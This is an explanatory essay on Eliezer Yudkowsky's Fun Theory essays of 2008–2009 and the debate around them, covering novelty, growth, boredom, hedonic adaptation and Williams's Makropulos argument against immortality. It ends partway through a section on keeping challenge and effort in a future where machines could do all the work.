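# Fun Theory: Describing the Structure of a Good Future Without Its Contents

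## What is fun theory, and what was it meant to settle?

Fun theory is the study of what would make a very good future worth living in, and of whether those things could run out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, developed it in a series of essays on the blog Overcoming Bias in December 2008 and January 2009. LessWrong Wiki's *The Fun Theory Sequence* lists 26 of them. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong soon afterwards and moved his older posts there. "Fun" here includes difficulty, friendship, discovery and control over one's own life as well as pleasure. LessWrong's topic page, *Fun Theory*, lists typical questions such as how much fun the universe contains and whether people will ever run out of it. Yudkowsky looked for conditions that people's lives in a good future would have to meet, whatever they did, and did not try to describe how they would spend their days.

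His name for such a future was Eutopia, "good place", as against "utopia", whose Greek parts mean only "no place".

### An argument about unlimited power

Yudkowsky shared the blog with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and through late 2008 they disagreed about how advanced AI would arrive. Hanson expected many competing parties to advance more or less together. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve itself so fast that it would soon outrun everyone else (a "hard takeoff"), and its goals would then determine the future of the world. He wanted its builders to make it a Friendly AI, meaning a very capable AI whose goals are good for people. On 15 December 2008 he complained that Hanson was accusing him of trying to take over the world, and asked what you would do with unlimited power, if somebody handed it to you, so as not to take over the world.

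The supposed power works with perfect precision and without side effects, and known physics does not limit it, though the quantities involved stay finite. The AI that carries out the orders need not be conscious, so it has no interests to respect. Yudkowsky added each of these conditions to remove an excuse, leaving only the person's own view of what would be good. A ruler who spies on opponents usually pleads that they might rebel, but nobody can rebel against unlimited power. A builder cannot argue that any intelligence will pursue its own ends, because this one has none. A legislator cannot argue that protecting everybody's rights requires letting "Fred the Deranged" give himself electric shocks all day, since a precise enough power could protect everybody's rights except Fred's.

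Yudkowsky treated doing nothing as one option among others, with consequences like the rest, and did not think it the best use of unlimited power. He cited an old argument, which he credited to Epicurus, that a god who can prevent evil and does not is malevolent. Likewise, someone who could cure the sick and does nothing leaves them sick. He also quoted the computer scientist Peter Norvig: "Refusing to act is like refusing to allow time to pass." But he wrote that murderers would still be responsible for their murders, and that a person who feared destroying the world by acting would be right to do nothing.

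Asking for more does not work as an answer either. In his youth Yudkowsky assumed that if intelligence was good, one should become as intelligent as possible as quickly as possible. Then he imagined having unlimited computing power and saw that however large he made his mind, he could always make it larger, so aiming for "more" gave him no stopping point. He then asked, for the first time, how fast a mind should grow if its owner is to live well. Population raises the same problem: a person who would create a quadrillion people has to explain why not a quintillion, and ends up having to say what makes a single life worth living.

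That leaves the modest reply, "It's not my place to decide; I leave it up to others." Yudkowsky held that whoever gives this reply is responsible for its consequences and should at least explain how it differs from doing nothing. Presumably this is because handing over the decision means choosing who receives it and under what rules, and a world shaped by majority vote will differ from one shaped by the strongest party. Leaving the decision to others may well be right, but it doesn't avoid making a choice.

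Hanson answered in the comments by imagining a ring of power, as in Tolkien, on a pedestal with a dozen people around it. Whoever grabs it first becomes invincible. If he thought no deal was possible and someone was about to reach for it, he would take it if he thought he would wield it better than the likely winner, accepting that others might see this as an act of war. Yudkowsky replied that the ring was already in Hanson's hand and asked what he would do next. Hanson said he would be very careful and ask for advice. Yudkowsky asked what advice he would give himself. Hanson said this was a difficult question that he would rather consider if the occasion ever came.

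The next day Yudkowsky wrote that Hanson had run from the question "like a startled squirrel". He meant it partly as praise, since plenty of people jump at the idea of absolute power, and he admitted that he had run from the same question for years. At first he had claimed that any superintelligence would inevitably do what was right. Later he had devised schemes for shaping a well-meaning one and letting it decide what to do with the world. He still planned to do this, but he no longer used the plan as a reason not to think about the answer himself. He had come to find it suspicious when people claim to have a procedure that reliably answers a hard question but have no idea how to begin answering it. An engineer can design an arithmetic chip by abstract reasoning alone, but never trying a sum by hand would be odd and not especially cautious.

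Yudkowsky also hoped to change Hanson's mind about the future. Hanson tended to forecast competitive settlers spreading outward, whom Yudkowsky called "rapacious hardscrapple frontier folk". Yudkowsky suspected that Hanson accepted this future because he had never pictured a better one in enough detail to regret losing it.

Hanson wrote that he had nothing against somebody working on plans for the ring, but he thought the ring unlikely and that too much attention to it would draw attention away from likelier futures. One commenter gave the good answer that the extreme case tests aims people already have. Somebody who thinks the meaning of life is to travel west should look at the land hundreds of miles west and, if it turns out to be unpleasant, ask why west seemed attractive. This reply also weakens a second objection from the same thread, that unlimited power would change a person so much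 that present guesses about its use are worthless. A guess can expose a mistake in what the present person wants even if it is wrong about what the changed person would do.

### Why nobody wants to live in utopia

Yudkowsky had avoided the question for so long because he expected to answer it badly. His example of a bad answer was a sermon by the Reverend Doctor George Hawes, which describes Heaven as a walled city 15,000 miles square, with streets of gold, room for 100 billion souls, and no slums, locks or policemen. Yudkowsky suggested that apes planning for human intelligence would similarly look forward to a lot more bananas.

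George Orwell had made the complaint at length in December 1943, in the left-wing weekly *Tribune*, under the pseudonym John Freeman (1943). He wrote that everyone wants to be rid of the evils that H. G. Wells abolishes in his novels of the future, such as war, dirt, disease and overwork, yet hardly anyone wants to live in the result. Jonathan Swift was a skilled satirist, but his ideal horses, the Houyhnhnms, lead reasonable lives without passion and seem rather glad to die. The Cratchits in *A Christmas Carol* do sound happy, and Orwell thought this was because they have enough to eat for once and Christmas comes only once a year. He concluded that people can describe happiness, and perhaps imagine it, only as relief from something. Overworked peasants, for example, dreamed of a Heaven of rest. He compared the makers of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks that happiness consists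 in not having toothache.

Yudkowsky took over the complaint and changed the diagnosis. In *Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun* (17 December 2008), as LessWrong's later summary has it, he blamed a correctable error. People who try to picture utopia imagine the moment when they hear the good news ("You don't have to work anymore!"), and they should imagine an ordinary day ten years on. They also fill the picture with things that they feel they ought to enjoy and do not. Endless hymn-singing survives in the popular picture of Heaven, on this account, because believers are supposed to enjoy praying and so nobody can point out the problem. (A reader who had spent two years at a Bible college objected that the closing chapters of Revelation, which describe the heavenly city, mention no such singing; another answered that the target was Heaven as people commonly imagine it.)

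If Orwell is right that happiness is imaginable only by contrast, every account of a lasting good life, however careful, will seem unappealing, and we can infer little from that about whether the life would be good to live. If Yudkowsky is right, a writer can do better by keeping to the ordinary day, and a future that still looks dreary when described that way probably has something wrong with it. Both men relied only on literary examples and their own reactions, but anyone can test Yudkowsky's version by trying the exercise.

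### What the theory was for

On 2 January 2009, with the series well under way, Yudkowsky gave his reasons for writing it. One was to give people hope. He argued that people will not work for the future, or sign up for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them), if they have never seen a picture of a future they would want to live in. Part of this was answering the fear of boredom. Critics of longer lives, especially Leon Kass of the President's Council on Bioethics, could rely on a widespread feeling that people would not know what to do with the extra centuries. Philosophers had pointed out flaws in the critics' arguments, but Yudkowsky thought the feeling would persist until somebody gave an example of something worth doing with all that time.

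Fun theory was also meant to counter theodicy, the attempt to justify God's permitting evil. A common defence is that a world without suffering would be a padded nursery in which nobody could become responsible or self-reliant. Anyone who can imagine nothing between the present world and the nursery has no good answer. Fun theory was supposed to supply one by describing a world that trains self-reliance better than ours does and leaves out, for instance, losing both legs because another driver crashed into you. This requires only a single clear improvement, not a description of the best possible world. It does not answer every theodicy. One reader replied that paradise needs its forbidden apple, because obedience without the possibility of evil is a farce. Another asked whether a paradise with a reversible way out would not be better than one with an irreversible way out. A third noticed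 that a finished fun theory would be evidence for God if it showed ours to be the best of all possible worlds.

Yudkowsky's remaining reason concerned AI. People who imagine a future without humans tend to remove something trivial, such as a taste for peanut butter, but still picture minds that love beauty and get bored with repetition. By writing out what a good life requires, he meant to show how much these people keep without noticing, and how little of it an AI with arbitrary goals would preserve.

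He was also fairly clear that the theory could not predict what a superintelligence would choose, or replace the plan of building one that would choose well. He advised readers to think vaguely about the hopes of the future and specifically about the horrors of the past, and to spend most of their time in the present. *31 Laws of Fun*, his summary, published on 26 January 2009, ends with a warning that imagining much better worlds in concrete detail can take the pleasure out of one's own life.

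### Blueprint, deferral and structural constraint

Someone with the power to shape the future could approach it in several ways. One is a blueprint, which fixes the future's institutions, activities or ends in advance. Hawes's city is a blueprint that specifies even the paving. The usual problem with blueprints is that people want different things. As a commenter on Yudkowsky's question to Hanson put it, if you carry out any single utopian vision, everyone who wanted a different one will hate you.

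Deferral leaves the contents of the future to a later judgement or procedure. Hanson's plan to ask for advice is a small example. Yudkowsky himself proposed a far more elaborate version in 2004, in which a powerful AI would follow what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

A structural constraint is a condition on the form of a good life or society that many different ways of living could satisfy. For example, the eighth of the 31 laws is that each individual's life should get better and better over time. A violinist and a beekeeper could both meet this condition, as could someone in an occupation not yet invented, but an eternity of identical pleasant afternoons would not. In the comments on the summary of the laws, one reader suggested that listing what to exclude from a world would be quicker than listing what to include, and another replied that a rule could do the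 sorting. Structural constraints come close to such a rule, although most also require something to be present. Orwell had similarly named human brotherhood as the direction and added that "detailed prophecy is not our business".

Yudkowsky addressed the laws to "the would-be author or futurist", and they reflect both audiences. By the count below, 23 concern the imagined world and the other eight mainly advise the person imagining it.

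| Laws | Subject |
|---|---|
| 3–9 | Challenge in place of drudgery, novelty, growing intelligence, engaged senses, steady improvement, pleasant surprises |
| 10–13 | Doing things by one's own strength, and a connected life that one steers oneself |
| 14–16 | Not living in the shadow of vastly superior minds or of six billion rivals; a real say in politics |
| 17–20 | Options, temptations and ready-made answers that do harm |
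| 21–22 | Dealing with other people, including the mismatch between the sexes |
| 23–24 | Caution about altering minds; the balance of pleasure and pain |
| 30 | Caring about something beyond oneself |
| 1, 2, 25–29, 31 | Advice to the person imagining: picture a typical day, leave out dutiful pleasures, expect to be shocked, do not rely on a villain for the plot |

The division is rough in places. Law 7, which passes on advice to ask what would excite you, and law 23, which recommends changing the environment before changing minds, could go on either side. Some laws also treat fiction and reality differently. For example, Yudkowsky ruled out abolishing pain in stories but left open whether a real future should do it. He presented the list as incomplete (he had not got round to humour) and left satisfying every law at once "as an exercise to the reader".

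The laws differ in how much they fix. Steady improvement rules out very little, while Law 21 advises against artificially perfect romantic partners, which begins to look like part of a blueprint. Yudkowsky's justification for the laws is closer to a deferral. In his guide to the essays, which the LessWrong user PeerInfinity copied to the site's wiki, he rested his arguments on asking readers whether, on reflection, this is what they would actually want. If reflection decides the matter, people who reflected longer could reject any of the laws, which would then be guesses about the result of a deferral. Can conditions like these exclude bad futures and still leave the choice among good ones to the people who will live in them, or do they become a blueprint or a deferral under scrutiny?

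## Why does a good life need novelty and growth, and could they run out?

Novelty and growth seem to prescribe less about the contents of a good future than any of Yudkowsky's other conditions, since neither names an activity, an institution or a taste. They are also his oldest concerns. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky (2002) asked whether eternal life would be boring, and whether each equal increase in fun would need exponentially more computation. Four of the 31 laws address these questions. Life should contain novelty (law 4). People should get smarter fast enough to absorb their old experiences, but not so fast that they cannot absorb the new intelligence (law 5). Life should steadily improve (law 8), and people should look forward to that improvement without knowing exactly what form it will take (law 9).

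A good life may not need novelty or growth. Someone who enjoys the same thing every day, and always will, doesn't lack anything he would notice.

### The 162,329th table leg

*Complex Novelty* (20 December 2008) opens with a man of this kind, Peer, from Greg Egan's science-fiction novel *Permutation City*, where people live as software. He has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before that he read every higher mathematics text in the central library and added some results to group theory. He has also written more than three hundred comic operas and spent 67 years studying the brain. A program that supervises his mind, the "exoself", gives him a new vocation at random intervals, and he finds each one engrossing.

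Yudkowsky was horrified by the passage, although Peer is perfectly content. He objected that Peer learned nothing from the latest leg that he had not learned from the first 162,328, and that a mind which changes so little is "scarcely experiencing time". He also took carving legs to be what remains once someone has used up the better pursuits. One reader of the novel disagreed, since the exoself picks vocations at random and the legs happened to come after the harder ones. The quoted passage supports the reader, but how many worthwhile pursuits there are does not depend on the novel's plot.

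Yudkowsky uses a Rubik's Cube as his first example. Someone solving one for the first time learns that a sequence of moves can act as a single tool, that some arrangements are impossible, and how to search. The second scramble may still be hard enough to enjoy, but those ideas are no longer new. Solving a 4×4×4 cube adds a little more, but probably nothing as basic. So learning is fun but also leaves less fun to be had, because an insight that applies to many problems makes all of them easier at once.

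This seems to imply that a smarter mind runs out of novelty sooner, because the better it generalises, the fewer examples it needs before the rest are stale. Chimpanzees can fill a lifetime with tasks that would bore a person within an hour. By this reasoning, Peer should make himself less intelligent, so that every table leg is a new challenge.

The reasoning leaves out the fact that a chimpanzee cannot understand the Cube at all. For any given mind, the problems worth doing lie between the trivial and the impossible, and Yudkowsky called these problems that mind's Fun Space. Learning moves both edges. Some problems become too easy to be interesting, while others go from impossible to very difficult, as group theory does for someone who has already worked through the Cube. A larger or better-designed brain moves the edges further. In a talk on games, the game designer Raph Koster describes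 the same two edges, saying that players get bored once they grasp a pattern and give up in frustration when they can find no pattern in the noise.

A person could go wrong by growing too slowly or too fast. Memories pile up, and Yudkowsky suspected that a mind would have to grow at some minimum rate to combine them into larger concepts and avoid being overwhelmed by unrelated memories. Growth also involves loss, because people would have to leave each level having tried only a tiny part of what it offered. Yudkowsky thought an improved existence would need no more tragedy than this.

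Yudkowsky argued that the supply of new problems would grow quickly enough as minds grew. The number of problems that a mind of N bits can represent grows like 2 to the power N. The worthwhile ones must be far fewer, but he argued that even if they grew only as N squared there would still be "way more fun than you can handle". However, whether a larger mind takes longer to run out also depends on how fast it gets through the problems. If its speed grows in proportion to N, a mind twice as large has four times as many problems and takes twice as long to finish them. If its speed grows as N cubed, the larger mind finishes sooner than the smaller one. Yudkowsky gave no estimate of the speed. His evidence was that human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but humans have much more than four times as much fun. This compares only two species, and a human may be biased in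 judging which has more fun.

### Can insights run out?

Even a growing mind could run out of deep ideas if their number were limited. Yudkowsky imagined a mind learning all of them, then the shallower ones, until the only new things left to learn were facts such as 845 times 109 being 92,105. He thought nobody was entitled to declare the list of insights complete, and he looked to the theory of computation for a reason to think it never will be.

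A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a fixed table of rules and has a fixed number of internal states. When started on a blank tape, some machines run for ever and others eventually stop. The Busy Beaver number BB(N) is the most steps that any N-state machine takes before stopping. For one to four states the numbers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 2008 mathematicians believed that BB(5) was 47,176,870, and an online collaboration proved it in 2024. The best lower bound for BB(6) when Yudkowsky wrote already had 2,880 digits.

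No program can compute BB(N) for every N. If one could, you could find out whether any machine ever stops by running it for BB(N) steps and checking whether it is still going, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide this. A finite stock of lessons that settled every question about these machines, and was precise enough to apply mechanically, would amount to such a program, so it cannot exist. Whatever methods people have collected, some larger machine will behave in a way that those methods cannot settle, and people will need something new. Yudkowsky describes this as "an infinite sequence of learnable deep insights" that do not reduce to earlier ones.

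He called the argument suggestive and not conclusive, which seems right. It proves that new truths never stop coming, but not that they are deep, and the times involved soon exceed anything physics allows. It gives even less reason to think anyone would enjoy them. Yudkowsky raised this last objection himself, in the voice of a reader who does not expect an eternity of slightly larger Turing machines to be exciting, and answered only that novelty is one dimension of fun among several. A commenter saw no difference between solving the nth irrelevant mathematical problem and turning the nth table leg. The same commenter expected people eventually to copy insights straight from one brain to another, after which a discovery would be an achievement only if nobody had made it before. That would greatly shrink the supply, because billions of people would be drawing on one stock.

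### How long can a life keep improving?

Under the eighth law, a good life should improve as well as vary, since a life could be endlessly varied and never get better. In *Continuous Improvement* (11 January 2009), Yudkowsky began his argument for improvement with emotional adaptation. He suggested that evolution shaped emotions to steer animals towards goals they can still reach, so satisfaction fades once they have reached a goal. Psychologists call the resulting pattern, in which people make progress but their happiness stays about the same, the hedonic treadmill.

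He cited the two best-known results, which come from a 1978 study by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They interviewed 22 winners of large lottery prizes, 22 people from the same neighbourhoods who had won nothing, and 29 people whom accidents had recently paralysed. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners' present happiness averaged 4.00 and their neighbours' averaged 3.82, a difference that could be due to chance. The accident victims averaged 2.96, well below the others but higher than most people would guess. With 22 winners, the study could have detected only a large effect. Each group was also interviewed only once, so the study could not show that anyone's happiness had risen and then fallen back.

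Later work suggests that some gains last. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw and compared large winners with matched players. The winners were still more satisfied with their lives, with no sign that the effect was fading. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller. If people can remain pleased with a better situation, a life can stay good without continuing to improve. That would make the case for the eighth law strongest for momentary pleasure, where people adapt most, and weaker for overall life satisfaction.

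Yudkowsky was reluctant to remove adaptation from the mind because he thought that contrast with lesser events may be part of what makes a good event feel good. He first asked how long the outside world could improve fast enough to keep up with adaptation. He wanted to work out how many years a person's best orgasm could keep improving by 10% a year before the neurotransmitters involved collapsed into a black hole. Using guessed inputs, he put the limit at 10^47 times the ordinary amount of neurotransmitters. The other estimates change what has to grow, and the table adds a doubling case as a further illustration.

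| Assumption | Room for growth | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure rises 10% a year and needs proportionally more neurotransmitter | 10^47-fold | Under 1,200 years |
| Pleasure rises 10% a year and the brain stores it as a 64-bit number | 10^308-fold | Under 7,500 years |
| Value rises 2% a year and grows as the cube of the mind's size | 10^80 atoms in the observable universe | About 28,000 years |
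| Each felt step needs twice the resources of the last | 10^40-fold | About 133 steps |
| The mind grows by a fixed amount each year | Whatever an expanding civilisation can reach | Until the end of the universe, in many cosmologies |

In the third estimate, value grows as the cube of the mind's size, so a 2% yearly rise in value needs only about 0.66% more matter each year. At that rate the mind becomes ten times larger every 350 years, and eighty tenfold increases take 28,000 years. This assumes the mind starts as a single atom. A human brain has roughly 10^26 atoms, which leaves 54 tenfold increases, or about 19,000 years.

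Steady percentage growth uses up even vast resources in relatively few steps, because the number of steps depends on the logarithm of the resources. If each step is a doubling, raising the available growth from 10^40 to 10^80 multiplies the resources by 10^40 but only doubles the number of steps, from 133 to 266. Yudkowsky had reason to fear that people would demand percentage growth. By Weber's law, people notice a change in a stimulus when it is a certain fraction of the existing stimulus, so someone holding a heavy weight needs a larger addition before it feels heavier. If improvements in life work like this, each noticeable step has to be bigger than the last.

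Hanson's solution was that economic value need not depend on the number of atoms, and Yudkowsky partly agreed. A memory card listing the longest-running Turing machines for the first 10,000 sizes might be worth an enormous amount to a mathematician, but nobody could enjoy its contents without enough computing power to follow the machines. Storing information densely doesn't help if using it is what takes the resources.

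Linear growth needs far fewer resources. If each mind and the population both grow by a constant amount each year, total demand rises with the square of time, while the volume of a civilisation expanding at nearly the speed of light rises with the cube. One commenter objected that, in current physics, the information a sphere can hold grows only with its surface area. That area also rises with the square of time, so the demand could still just about fit. Yudkowsky concluded that the rate of improvement people need for an acceptable life determines their maximum lifespan.

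The eighth law specifies no rate of improvement. A life that gained half as much each year as the year before would always be getting better, though its total gain would never reach twice the first year's. It would satisfy the law's wording, but after a few decades nobody living it could tell that it was still improving. How demanding the law is therefore depends on whether minds respond to amounts or to proportions, which Yudkowsky left open. Readers suggested less demanding arrangements that might feel like improvement without involving any. One proposed making life worse too gradually for anyone to notice, then better in large, pleasant steps. Another thought he could be content with ups and downs of fixed size because his memory was poor.

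### Pleasant surprises

Yudkowsky also thought it mattered how people learn about the good things ahead of them. In *Justified Expectation of Pleasant Surprises* (15 January 2009), posted on Overcoming Bias, he complained of a computer game that showed players from the start every ability they could later acquire. Players got all the good news at once, then spent a long time comparing their weak present selves with their strong future ones. He asked readers to imagine two worlds in which people gain new abilities with age. In one, everybody knows what those abilities are, and in the other, older people refuse to discuss certain aspects of growing up. He found his will to live stronger in the second world, because he would want to see what came next.

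Yudkowsky wanted people to have good reason for hope. Someone who has often been pleasantly surprised, at irregular intervals, can reasonably expect more pleasant surprises without knowing what they will be. He thought that going without such hope for a long time can destroy a person as thoroughly as a catastrophe. He admitted that he could not think of a good experiment showing that a surprise gives more pleasure than a gift announced beforehand.

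The readers who designed games for a living mostly disagreed. Players who cannot see where a choice leads discover at the tenth level that they should have chosen differently at the sixth, and they feel cheated. Many also enjoy planning, or looking forward to one particular ability. Yudkowsky replied that showing players what lies ahead was one design flaw making up for another. It is necessary in a game with one right path and irreversible choices, he argued, but a game with many routes to each goal could leave room for surprises. One reader suggested showing people the next level or two and hiding the third. That fits Yudkowsky's final wording of the ninth law, which ruled out only exact knowledge. The version with the secretive elders is much harder to accept, and several readers said they would feel that somebody else was running their lives.

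### Boredom and the efficient learner

Yudkowsky argued in *In Praise of Boredom* (18 January 2009) that a sufficiently intelligent being would not necessarily get bored. If it would, there would be no need to list novelty among the things worth protecting. The opposing argument treats boredom as simply what learning well feels like. Anyone choosing between familiar and unfamiliar options must sometimes try the unfamiliar ones, or they may never find the best, so every good learner should eventually tire of what it knows and explore. A standard problem from statistics, the two-armed bandit, shows why this argument fails.

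A player has a million tries on two slot machines. One pays out on 60% of tries and the other on 50%, and she does not know which is which. She has to try both to find out, and each try on the worse machine costs her a tenth of a win on average. In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved how little of this exploring any strategy can get away with if it is to do well whatever the true rates are. Over a long run of T tries, the number spent on the worse machine is at least about ln T divided by D, where D measures how much each of those tries reveals about which machine is worse. Here

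D = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204,

and ln 1,000,000 is about 13.8, which gives roughly 680 tries. The bound is exact only in the limit of very long runs, but it shows the scale. An efficient player spends some 680 tries on the worse machine and more than 999,000 on the better one. A thousand times as many tries would add only about 340 to the 680.

Such a player does explore, and then she all but stops. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that wants nothing except paperclips. It would put a lot of effort into finding better methods at first, less as the search paid less, and in the end it would use the best known method over and over. The bandit is simpler than life, because its odds never change. If they drifted, an efficient player would have to keep checking, but only as often as checking paid. People go on wanting new stories and new places when the search has stopped being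 useful for anything else. Evolution may have given humans boredom as a means of exploring, much as it gave them sex as a means of reproducing, and in both cases people now want the thing for itself. So a taste for novelty is a value of its own, and a mind could be an excellent learner without it. (What a future built by such a mind would lose is a question for later.)

People's desire for novelty is also selective. Nobody wants to tire of breathing, and playing the same level of Super Mario Brothers forever is repetitive even if the pixels change shade each time. Yudkowsky proposed that people should seek novelty at a middle level. Below it are things like breathing that nobody can avoid repeating, and above it are things like thinking and caring about other people, which stay the same while what a person thinks about changes. He illustrated the top level with a conscious chess computer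 that enjoys every game as new until it gains access to its own program and sees the same few steps repeating. He had a small fear that finally understanding intelligence would do the same to him. One reader replied that a musician who can analyze a Bach partita completely still enjoys it.

In the comments on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson objected by asking whether this was the human concept of boredom or only Yudkowsky's. He wrote that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and that when they want a new car or a promotion, they want status rather than to learn something. Another reader noted that people who must have the latest *Final Fantasy* would use up far more resources on fun than people who have played *Mario Kart* thousands of times. A defender of Yudkowsky answered that even steady lives vary more from year to year than they seem to, and that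 people would find real repetition unbearable.

The psychologist Shigehiro Oishi and colleagues have studied the psychologically rich life, meaning one full of varied, interesting experiences that change how a person sees things. In a study published in 2020, they asked people in nine countries to choose a happy, meaningful or psychologically rich life as their ideal. Between roughly 7% and 17% chose the rich one, depending on the country. The researchers also asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans to name their greatest regret and imagine undoing it. About 28% of the Americans and 35% of the Koreans said this would have made their lives richer, rather than happier or more meaningful. Most people, then, do not put novelty first. But a forced choice of one ideal shows little about how much variety the others would give up, and someone who picks a happy life may assume it includes plenty of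 variety.

In 2014 Timothy Wilson and colleagues left people alone in a room for 15 minutes with nothing to do except think or press a button that gave them an electric shock. All of them had felt the shock before and said they would pay to avoid it, yet 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed the button at least once. People evidently dislike having nothing to do. But the shock was familiar and taught them very little, so the experiment is better evidence that people need stimulation than that they need insight. Fifteen minutes is also a short time from which to judge a life of centuries. Yudkowsky conceded that boredom as it exists now probably responds to surface features such as predictability and effort. He meant his account as a proposal for how boredom should work in the long run.

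### Williams and the woman who lived too long

The classic argument that novelty must run out comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams's 1973 essay "The Makropulos Case", named after a play by Karel Čapek. In the play, Elina Makropulos has taken an elixir of life and, by Williams's count, has been 42 for three hundred years. Everything bores her, and she says that singing and silence are the same in the end. She refuses another dose and dies.

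Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, explain the distinction on which Williams's argument depends. Some desires are conditional on staying alive. A person who expects to live wants food and painkillers, but wanting them is no reason to go on living. Other desires, which Williams called categorical, do give such a reason, like the desire to finish a book or to see a child grow up. Williams thought that Elina had lost all of her categorical desires because everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character had already happened. Someone might escape this tedium by changing character and acquiring new desires, but Williams doubted that the person who survived would still be the same one, or that the present person would have any reason to want that later life.

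The American philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 by distinguishing pleasures that exhaust themselves, such as climbing a mountain once to prove that you can, from repeatable ones. As Against Professional Philosophy (2020) summarises him, repeatable pleasures can keep giving people a reason to live without end so long as they space them out and don't pursue them obsessively. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who had been drinking water for 62 years and still liked it. One of Yudkowsky's readers made the same point about eating strawberries every six months.

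Their second reply concerns projects directed at something other than oneself. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to understand the universe, and says it is hard to imagine her ever finishing. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin mention curing diseases and reading novels, since others will have written more novels by the time an immortal reader finishes the present ones. The novels are the better example, because a good future should not depend on an endless supply of new diseases. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin suspect that Williams's followers are picturing a library with a very large but fixed number of books, which anyone with enough time could finish.

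Yudkowsky would reply to Williams that the library keeps growing, and that readers can grow too and come to understand books that were once beyond them. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin doubt that the good things in life are much like books. They criticise the philosopher Shelly Kagan for writing as though a person who has seen enough paintings has got everything paintings have to offer. People do not value friendship for a stock of information that might run out, and nobody says that friendship has nothing new to offer after a certain number of friends. The criticism applies to Yudkowsky as well. He measured what human history has to offer by imagining all its adventures and loves, deleting the duplicates, and keeping only one of any lessons "that had the same moral", a procedure that would delete most friendships.

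A life that breaks the fourth and eighth laws could still be worth continuing. Fischer describes a comfortable one, with good meals and music every week and great sex once a month, forever. He agrees that it lacks much of what people care about and claims only that it would give someone a reason not to die. Yudkowsky was asking what would make a life very good, which is a higher standard. His laws are more plausible as conditions on the best lives than on lives worth living at all, though his use of "should" doesn't settle which he meant.

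Yudkowsky accepts the second option in Williams's dilemma, in which people change. He admitted that he could not imagine any version of himself the size of a galaxy. He wanted to live one more day and expected to want the same tomorrow, so his wish to live forever was only this wish repeated. Each self has its own projects and can see far enough ahead to want the next stretch of life. This does not show that the person at the start has any reason to want the life at the end, but ordinary lives have the same gap. A seven-year-old has no reason to look forward to most of what will matter to her at fifty, and few people think she would be better off dying before her interests change.

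Yudkowsky can also answer Williams without an infinite supply of insights. According to a summary by IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, Samuel Scheffler pointed out that Williams's example is not really about living for ever. Elina is tired of life at 342, so if the argument works it applies to any very long life. To answer it in that form, Yudkowsky needs only enough insights for some thousands of years, and his case for that much is stronger than anything he drew from Busy Beaver numbers. Even people who never aged would have accidents. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin cite an estimate by the longevity researcher Steven Austad that someone immune to ageing and disease would live 5,775 years on average, well short of the point at which 2% yearly growth runs out of atoms. They use the figure to answer a different worry, that people with unlimited time would never get round to anything,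 because an ageless person could still die tomorrow and so would still have reasons not to put things off.

More novelty does not fully answer the worry, however. Kagan's bored mathematician admits there are problems he has not solved and asks "so what?" He has lost interest, so more problems would not help him. Whether this happens to someone may depend mostly on temperament, as the philosopher Connie Rosati argues in a passage that Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote. Some people find nearly everything interesting, others are content with very little, and an unlucky few have narrow interests and tire of them quickly. If she is right, no single amount of novelty would suit everyone, and a world that followed the fourth law would have to let people find the amount that suits them.

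## Why keep difficulty and other people in a world that could remove both?

If machines did all the work and did it better, people could have endless new things to learn and still have nothing to do. LessWrong's page on fun theory mentions the fear that superhumanly intelligent machines will take care of every need and leave no challenge, and so no fun. Machines could also make people unnecessary to one another by being better company. Yudkowsky responded that people should keep much of what machines could remove, including hard work, the chance of failing, perhaps some pain, and one another's company.

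### Better work instead of less work

*High Challenge* (19 December 2008) extends a familiar prediction that machines will do everything, including engineering, and people will play computer games to avoid boredom. But good games contain tasks that take effort, so there will be programs that help with the hard parts. It then seems wasteful to employ one programmer to make a game harder and another to make it easier. The game might as well be easy from the start, and eventually it is just a screen that displays "YOU WIN" forever.

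Each step toward removing difficulty sounds good to somebody who is tired, so Yudkowsky's third law warns against abolishing work altogether. It recommends getting rid of the drudgery so that people have room for better challenges. One reader replied that work means whatever you would rather have someone else do, like cleaning the toilet, so we should get rid of all of it. The two barely disagree, since Yudkowsky would also give up cleaning the toilet and wanted to keep the activities that people would miss.

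Yudkowsky based his argument on a distinction between two kinds of goals. Some are states of the world at a given time, which he called three-dimensional, and others are processes that extend through time, which he called four-dimensional. Curing cancer is the first kind, so once nobody has cancer, the goal can no longer occupy anyone. A purpose that is to last very long therefore has to be a process that is good to pursue.

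Yudkowsky did not want the argument for challenge to become a reason for leaving problems unsolved. Suppose you have worked on a cancer cure for twenty years, learning a great deal and making friends, and an alien superintelligence offers you the cure for thirty dollars. His advice is to "shut up and take it", because the suffering of even one patient outweighs any fun you were having. The argument applies only to difficulties whose removal would not rescue anybody.

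People can value a process as well as its outcome. In Yudkowsky's example of a race, it matters to a runner that the other runners are real, that nobody has fixed the result, and that she runs with her own skill and willpower instead of pressing a button marked "Win". A reader objected that memories are physically part of the present, so a world in which people remember a worthwhile journey is as good as one in which they made it. But somebody could build the same present with false memories of a journey that nobody made, and anyone who thinks this would be worse cares about the process itself.

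Laws 10 and 11, from the essay *Living By Your Own Strength*, extend this to tools. Hunter-gatherers strung their own bows and whittled their own flutes, while most people today depend on devices they could neither make nor explain. Yudkowsky accepted that modern civilisation needs specialists, but he thought a richer one could let people acquire more abilities themselves, and that its inhabitants should seem more formidable than we do. He advised asking what those inhabitants could do with their own brains and bodies, or with tools they understand how to build.

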